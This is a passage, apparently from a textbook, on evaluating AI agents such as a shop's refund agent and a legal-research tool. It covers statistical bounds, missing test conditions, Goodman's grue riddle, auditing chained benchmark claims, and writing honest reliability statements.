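If $n$ randomly drawn conversations all succeed, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate at 95% confidence is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, the same formula as in the screening pilot. For 300 conversations, the limit is about 1%, and $3/n$ gives nearly the same answer. One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Because the draws are random, this bound covers conditions that nobody has listed, but it limits only the total failure rate. A condition that occurs in one conversation in 500 and always makes the agent fail has a 55% chance of not appearing in 300 draws. At a shop with 100,000 refund conversations a year, that condition would cause 200 failures, fewer than the 1,000 that a 1% failure rate would produce. If the evaluator chose the 300 conversations herself, the bound holds only for her mix of conversations. In either case, it holds only if the grader notices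 every failure.

### Other signs of a missing condition

The evaluator can also check her model by leaving a family of conditions out of the test and predicting the results for it. She might leave out every conversation with a gift recipient, because holding back tasks at random can't separate conditions that always occur together in the test, as with Burden and colleagues' agent 23. If her model treats all askers alike, and the agent succeeds with 85% of buyers, she should predict 85% for gift recipients too and write that down before running those conversations. With 60 conversations, chance could move the result about 9 points either way. If only 40 succeed, or 67%, her model leaves out something that matters about gift recipients, perhaps that they don't know the buyer's email address. A good prediction for one family is only weak evidence about the next, so she can repeat the check with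 others.

Failures may also cluster in a way that the listed variables don't explain. To notice this, the evaluator has to record details beyond those variables, such as the product, the time of day, the length of the messages and the colleague who wrote the test case. Suppose 60 of 600 conversations fail, and 18 of those failures are among the 60 conversations about orders paid for partly with a voucher. If vouchers made no difference, she would expect only about six failures in that group. But some clusters will occur by chance. If she checks 20 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance level, she can expect one false alarm on average. She should therefore confirm the effect with new paired tests, with and without a voucher, before adding vouchers to the list.

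After release, she can check the list against incidents in use. She should pick only incidents that happened after she finished the list, because any she used to write it will fit automatically. She tries to describe each one with the variables and levels she already has. If she can, but no test included that combination, the tests missed it. If she needs a new variable to describe what went wrong, the list was missing one. When the agent passed every test of a situation but fails there in use, one incident may be bad luck, but several suggest that something not on the list differs between the real cases and the test cases.

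She should also compare the overall failure rates. Suppose the test results, reweighted to the real mix of conditions, predict that 12% of conversations will fail, but 19% of 1,000 real ones do. That difference is far too large to be chance. Either the agent does worse in the listed conditions than it did in the test, or some real conversations involve conditions that aren't on the list. To get the real rate, someone has to grade a random sample of conversations, because counting complaints would miss the many customers who give up on their refund without complaining.

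## Stating what the results support

After running and checking her tests, the evaluator has to write down what they show. The shop wants to know about customers who have not written in yet, but the results alone don't determine how much she can justifiably say about them.

### Green, grue and good at refunds

In *The New Riddle of Induction*, Nelson Goodman (1955) explained the difficulty with an invented colour. Suppose every emerald examined before some time $t$ is green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it was examined before $t$ and is green, or was not examined before $t$ and is blue. These emeralds are then both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well, but they predict different colours for any emerald not examined before $t$.

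Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition needs a time depends on the language one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before $t$, otherwise green) would have to mention a time to define "green". His own solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, was that people prefer "green" because they have used it in many more past predictions. This helps less with AI agents, because the long record of "reasoning" and "following a policy" in predictions about people doesn't show that these terms work equally well for predicting what language models do.

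Brett Reynolds applies the riddle to AI tests in *When benchmark inferences do not compose*. Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with the relevant texts. It may be good at legal reasoning in general, at answering questions about supplied texts, or only at recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the model's results on the test, but they can lead to different predictions about how it would handle a lawyer's request to find current law, compare sources and write a memo with citations.

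More questions of the same kind may not settle what a test result shows. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* gives the example of an epidemic, where the number of recorded cases depends on the number of infections and the share that doctors detect. A count of 1,000 could mean 2,000 infections with half detected, or 10,000 with a tenth detected. Testing a random sample of the population would help determine which is right, but counting the recorded cases more carefully would not.

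If every customer who got a refund gave an order number, the evaluator can test customers who don't have one to see whether the agent succeeds only when it has the number. She can't rule out every other reading of the results, because someone can always invent another using a contrived property like "grue". She should test those she has some reason to take seriously, such as a past failure or a warning from a clerk.

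### Auditing a claim link by link

Claims about agents often combine several studies. For example, a developer reports a benchmark score, a law firm measures how well its lawyers catch errors, and someone concludes from both that the finished work will be good. Generalizability theory estimates how well a score generalizes across conditions within one study's design, and causal transportability deals with applying causal effects found in one setting to another. Reynolds proposes an audit of the links between separate studies of any kind.

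The evaluator first records five things about each study. For a legal benchmark and a firm's use of an AI research tool, they might be these:

| | Benchmark | Use at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Object | one version of a model | the model with a legal database, instructions and review by a lawyer |
| Population | new questions written to the same templates | two kinds of research request from the firm's files |
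| Conditions | fixed prompt, supplied texts, automatic scoring | the firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | correct answer | serious defect left in the final memo |
| Period | date of the test | the next six months |

Calling both columns "legal tasks" would hide the differences in all five entries. At each step from one study to the next, the evaluator compares the entries and asks for evidence about each difference. Even a change of period can matter. Reynolds cites Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, in which a single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023–2024 but only 64% after reasoning models arrived.

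Two true results may be unrelated. In an example from Reynolds, a model correctly answers 90% of questions about supplied text, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Multiplying these rates gives 89%, which isn't the share of sound memos. Neither study measured how often relevant cases were left out. If the tool also overlooks a controlling case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the memos are defective.

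A chain can also fail when all five entries match. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $D$ the state of its draft and $Z$ the state of the final memo. Then

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d, B)\,P(D=d \mid B).$$

For each possible kind of draft, the formula multiplies the chance that a system with this score produces it by the chance that the draft leads to a given final result, then adds up the products. A study of reviewers usually gives only $P(Z \mid D)$, which is an average over systems. Using it in the formula is safe if, among drafts with the same outcome, the success of the review doesn't depend on the benchmark score.

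Invented figures show what can happen otherwise. Out of 100 draft memos each, a high-scoring system produces 10 defective ones and a low-scoring system produces 40. Reviewers catch 45 of these 50, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts that reviewers will miss one defective memo from the high-scoring system and four from the low-scoring one. But suppose the low-scoring system's only defect is invented citations, which reviewers always catch, while the high-scoring system's only defect is omitted cases, which they catch half the time. Reviewers then miss five defective memos from the high-scoring system and none from the low-scoring one. The ranking reverses because the prediction omitted a variable, the type of defect.

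Finally, the evaluator marks each link as supported, defeated or unresolved, using a rule she set before seeing the results. These marks should affect decisions about use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency* recommends narrowing or postponing a use when the evidence is insufficient, and suspending it and reconsidering past decisions when the evidence contradicts the claim.

### A legal-research tool

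Legal publishers advertised research tools as free of hallucinations, meaning invented or false information, because the tools retrieved text from trusted databases. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. This audit is meant to catch claims like the publishers', which inferred the accuracy of finished answers from the quality of one component. Nobody had published evidence that a good database kept those answers free of errors.

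Those figures describe tools from 2024. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports a newer test in which AI tools beat lawyers on accuracy. The test's overall score weights accuracy at 50%, the quality of the cited sources at 40% and presentation at 10%. If each part is scored from 0 to 100, a correct and well-presented answer with no reliable source could get 60, so a firm that can't accept bad citations needs the separate scores.

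Reynolds illustrates the audit with an imaginary employment-law group in Ontario. The group is considering a tool built on a model with a high legal-reasoning score. The tool searches the firm's database and drafts a memo, which a lawyer reviews line by line. The firm wants to use the tool for two questions: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice of dismissal is reasonable.

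The firm takes 200 past requests of each kind, each from a different client's file. Before anyone sees a draft, two lawyers independently list the authorities that each memo must cite. The tool writes two drafts of each memo, one normally and one after testers put similar but irrelevant cases near the top of its search results. Different lawyers review the two drafts. Scorers who don't know which condition a memo came from look for citations that don't lead to any source, cited passages that don't support the point, and missing authorities.

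The firm will accept serious defects in at most 3% of final memos. A claim is supported if the upper 95% limit on the defect rate is below 3% and no final memo has a citation that leads nowhere. It is defeated if the lower limit is above 3% or if even one such citation remains. Anything else is unresolved. Reynolds invented these results:

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Limit on final defect rate | Final memos' dead citations | Mark |
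|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | upper, 2.35% | 0 | supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | upper, 3.11% | 0 | unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | lower, 5.90% | 2 | defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | lower, 8.41% | 3 | defeated |

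A lawyer's review reduced the number of defective memos from 38 to 1 for ordinary termination requests, but only from 52 to 18 for ordinary notice requests. So even when a lawyer checks everything, the level of protection depends on the type of request.

The unresolved row narrowly missed the standard. Two defects in 208 memos would have passed, so the report should give the limits as well as the marks. The firm can collect more test cases of that kind, but it must not combine the two termination rows. Combining them would give three defects in 400 memos and an upper limit of about 1.9%, which would look like a pass but would no longer measure the defect rate for searches with irrelevant cases.

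The results also don't show whether a higher benchmark score goes with fewer defects in the firm's drafts, because the firm tested only one tool, with a single score, on all 400 requests. To find out, it would need to run several systems on the same requests. It doesn't need to do this for its own decision, because it has directly measured the outcome it cares about and can use that as evidence instead of the benchmark. Nobody has tested a later version of the model or database, so how one would perform is also unresolved.

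### Differences that an average erases

Reports sometimes omit details that the next evaluator needs. Reynolds describes three sets of 100 test items, scored from 0 to 1 under ordinary and altered conditions. The average change is zero in all three sets. In the first, no score changes. In the second, 50 scores rise by 0.20 and 50 fall by 0.20. In the third, no score changes, but ten items have a high expected loss of 0.80 under both conditions.

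If $\delta_i$ is the change in item $i$, the average size of the changes is

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\delta_i|.$$

This measure is 0.20 for the set with rises and falls, and zero for the other two. It still doesn't reveal the ten bad items, because they were equally bad before and after. Reynolds confirmed this in a simulation where the true values were known. The estimated decline was 0.0013 in the tenth of items that worsened the most, while the estimated loss was 0.7911 in the tenth with the highest risk. An evaluator who reported only changes would have correctly called the highest-risk items stable, but a customer would have met the failures every time.

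In practice, rises and falls in accuracy on individual questions do cancel out in the average. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long strings of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 19.7 points. For the newer GPT-5.5, average accuracy rose by 0.3 points, while accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 10.0. The figures for the worst tenth allow for the drop that selecting those questions would produce by chance alone. The affected questions also differed from model to model, so an evaluator can't use one model's results to predict which questions another will get wrong.

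A report on the refund agent should therefore give results for each level of the important variables, and the evaluator should keep the record of every conversation. If the shop later decides to send closed-card cases to a clerk, it can then work out the agent's success rate on the remaining cases, which it couldn't do from a single total.

### Whether the audit adds anything

One objection is that the audit repeats an established theory. In argument-based validity, which Michael Kane developed for educational tests, the tester sets out every step from a score to its intended use and supports every assumption. A complete argument of that kind would already include the assumptions that link one step to the next.

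Reynolds accepts this and doesn't claim to have found a gap in Kane's theory, but replies that Kane's rule about a chain being as strong as its weakest link assumes the studies already form a chain. With AI systems, different organizations often produce the studies and someone assembles them later, so the evaluator first has to check whether they connect. The audit gives her a routine for doing so.

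That is a reasonable defence of a checklist, but its value depends on whether people who use it find more mistakes. Reynolds proposes studying this but has no results yet. The routine also works better for some mistakes than for others, because anyone can compare five entries in a table, but it takes knowledge of the work to suspect that reviewers catch invented citations more easily than missing cases.

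### A coverage record for agents

Banks face the same problem with agents that handle payments or suspicious transactions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for each agent in use. The document's one claim is that the agent works reliably at a stated level of independence, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls.

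Part of the evidence is a coverage record, in which the evaluator lists the operating conditions, actions, possible consequences and safeguards she tested, explains how she tested them, and notes the gaps. Hsu and colleagues want the tests to include routine work, requests just outside the agent's task, failed tools, conflicting instructions, hostile input and slow handovers to people. They don't prescribe a way of counting coverage.

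Each result comes with a description of how the test environment differed from real use, for example in its data, permissions, response times or customers. The document also records whether each entry came from a measurement, the system's settings, a written policy or someone's word. This matters when sources conflict, as when a policy gives the agent read-only access but its login allows it to change records.

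If staff approve nearly all of an agent's proposals without checking them, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more independent than its settings suggest. They recommend occasionally inserting wrong but harmless proposals, and blocking them before they take effect, to see whether reviewers notice.

In one example, an agent investigates suspicious bank transactions. It may read records, draft a report and recommend a decision, but it may not close a case or contact a customer. Inventing a fact in a report counts as a failure regardless of the average score. The claim excludes several kinds of money laundering and expires after a month, or earlier if the model, its tools, its controls or the kinds of case change. The scheme is a working draft, and its first planned trial will test whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words.

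### Two statements about the refund agent

Suppose the evaluator has tested version 3 of the refund agent and has to report to the shop's owner. With invented results, a statement that claims too much might read:

> The refund agent is 93% reliable. We tested it in 1,000 conversations covering all major refund scenarios. It follows the returns policy and copes well with unexpected problems, so it is ready to take over refunds from our clerks.

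The 93% comes from the test, where far fewer customers left out the order number than in the chat window. "All major refund scenarios" is too vague to show which conditions occurred or in what combinations. The successes also fit descriptions other than "follows the returns policy", since an agent can get many refunds right without using the policy. "Unexpected problems" includes problems that nobody tried. Whether the agent should replace the clerks also depends on the clerks' error rate and the cost of mistakes, and the test measured neither.

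A statement that the tests support is longer:

> Version 3 of the refund agent, as configured on 2 November, correctly settled 316 of 400 refund requests of up to $200 (79%, with a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 83%). We drew the requests at random from the September and October chat logs and replayed them with a simulated customer. The agent succeeded with 228 of the 240 customers who gave an order number (95%) and 88 of the 160 who did not (55%). If half of all customers left out the number, the overall success rate would fall to about 75%. Before the test, the shop had set a minimum of 90% for each group, which the agent met only for simulated customers who gave the number. In separate tests, we varied the order number, the language, the items to refund and the original payment method, covering every pair of their values. We also ran 60 tasks with and without a payment time-out, which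 turned 18 successes into failures. The 79% excludes all these runs. We held fixed the model that plays the customer, the returns policy and the agent's tools. In a pilot of 200 real conversations, the agent did 4 points worse than in simulated copies of them, give or take 8 points, so we don't know whether it meets the 90% minimum with real customers. We have no separate result for gift recipients, because the logs do not identify them. We did not test strangers posing as the buyer, attachments that contain instructions, or orders that a clerk is refunding at the same time. The sample contains no Christmas returns, and we estimate that about 6% of requests in a similar period will be of a kind missing from the sample. A change to the model, the scaffold, the policy or the payment service would require new tests. We recommend a trial limited to customers with an order number, with a clerk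 approving each refund. We would withdraw that recommendation if the agent paid a stranger even once.

The owner can argue with this statement. She might know that gift recipients are common, or that the payment service is due for an update next month.

The evaluator could still misuse the format. Reynolds warns that someone can rescue a failing claim by narrowing it until it passes. Limiting the claim to "customers with an order number" might look like such a rescue, but the shop had set a minimum for each group before the test. If the evaluator had noticed the difference only afterwards, she would have needed new conversations to confirm it.
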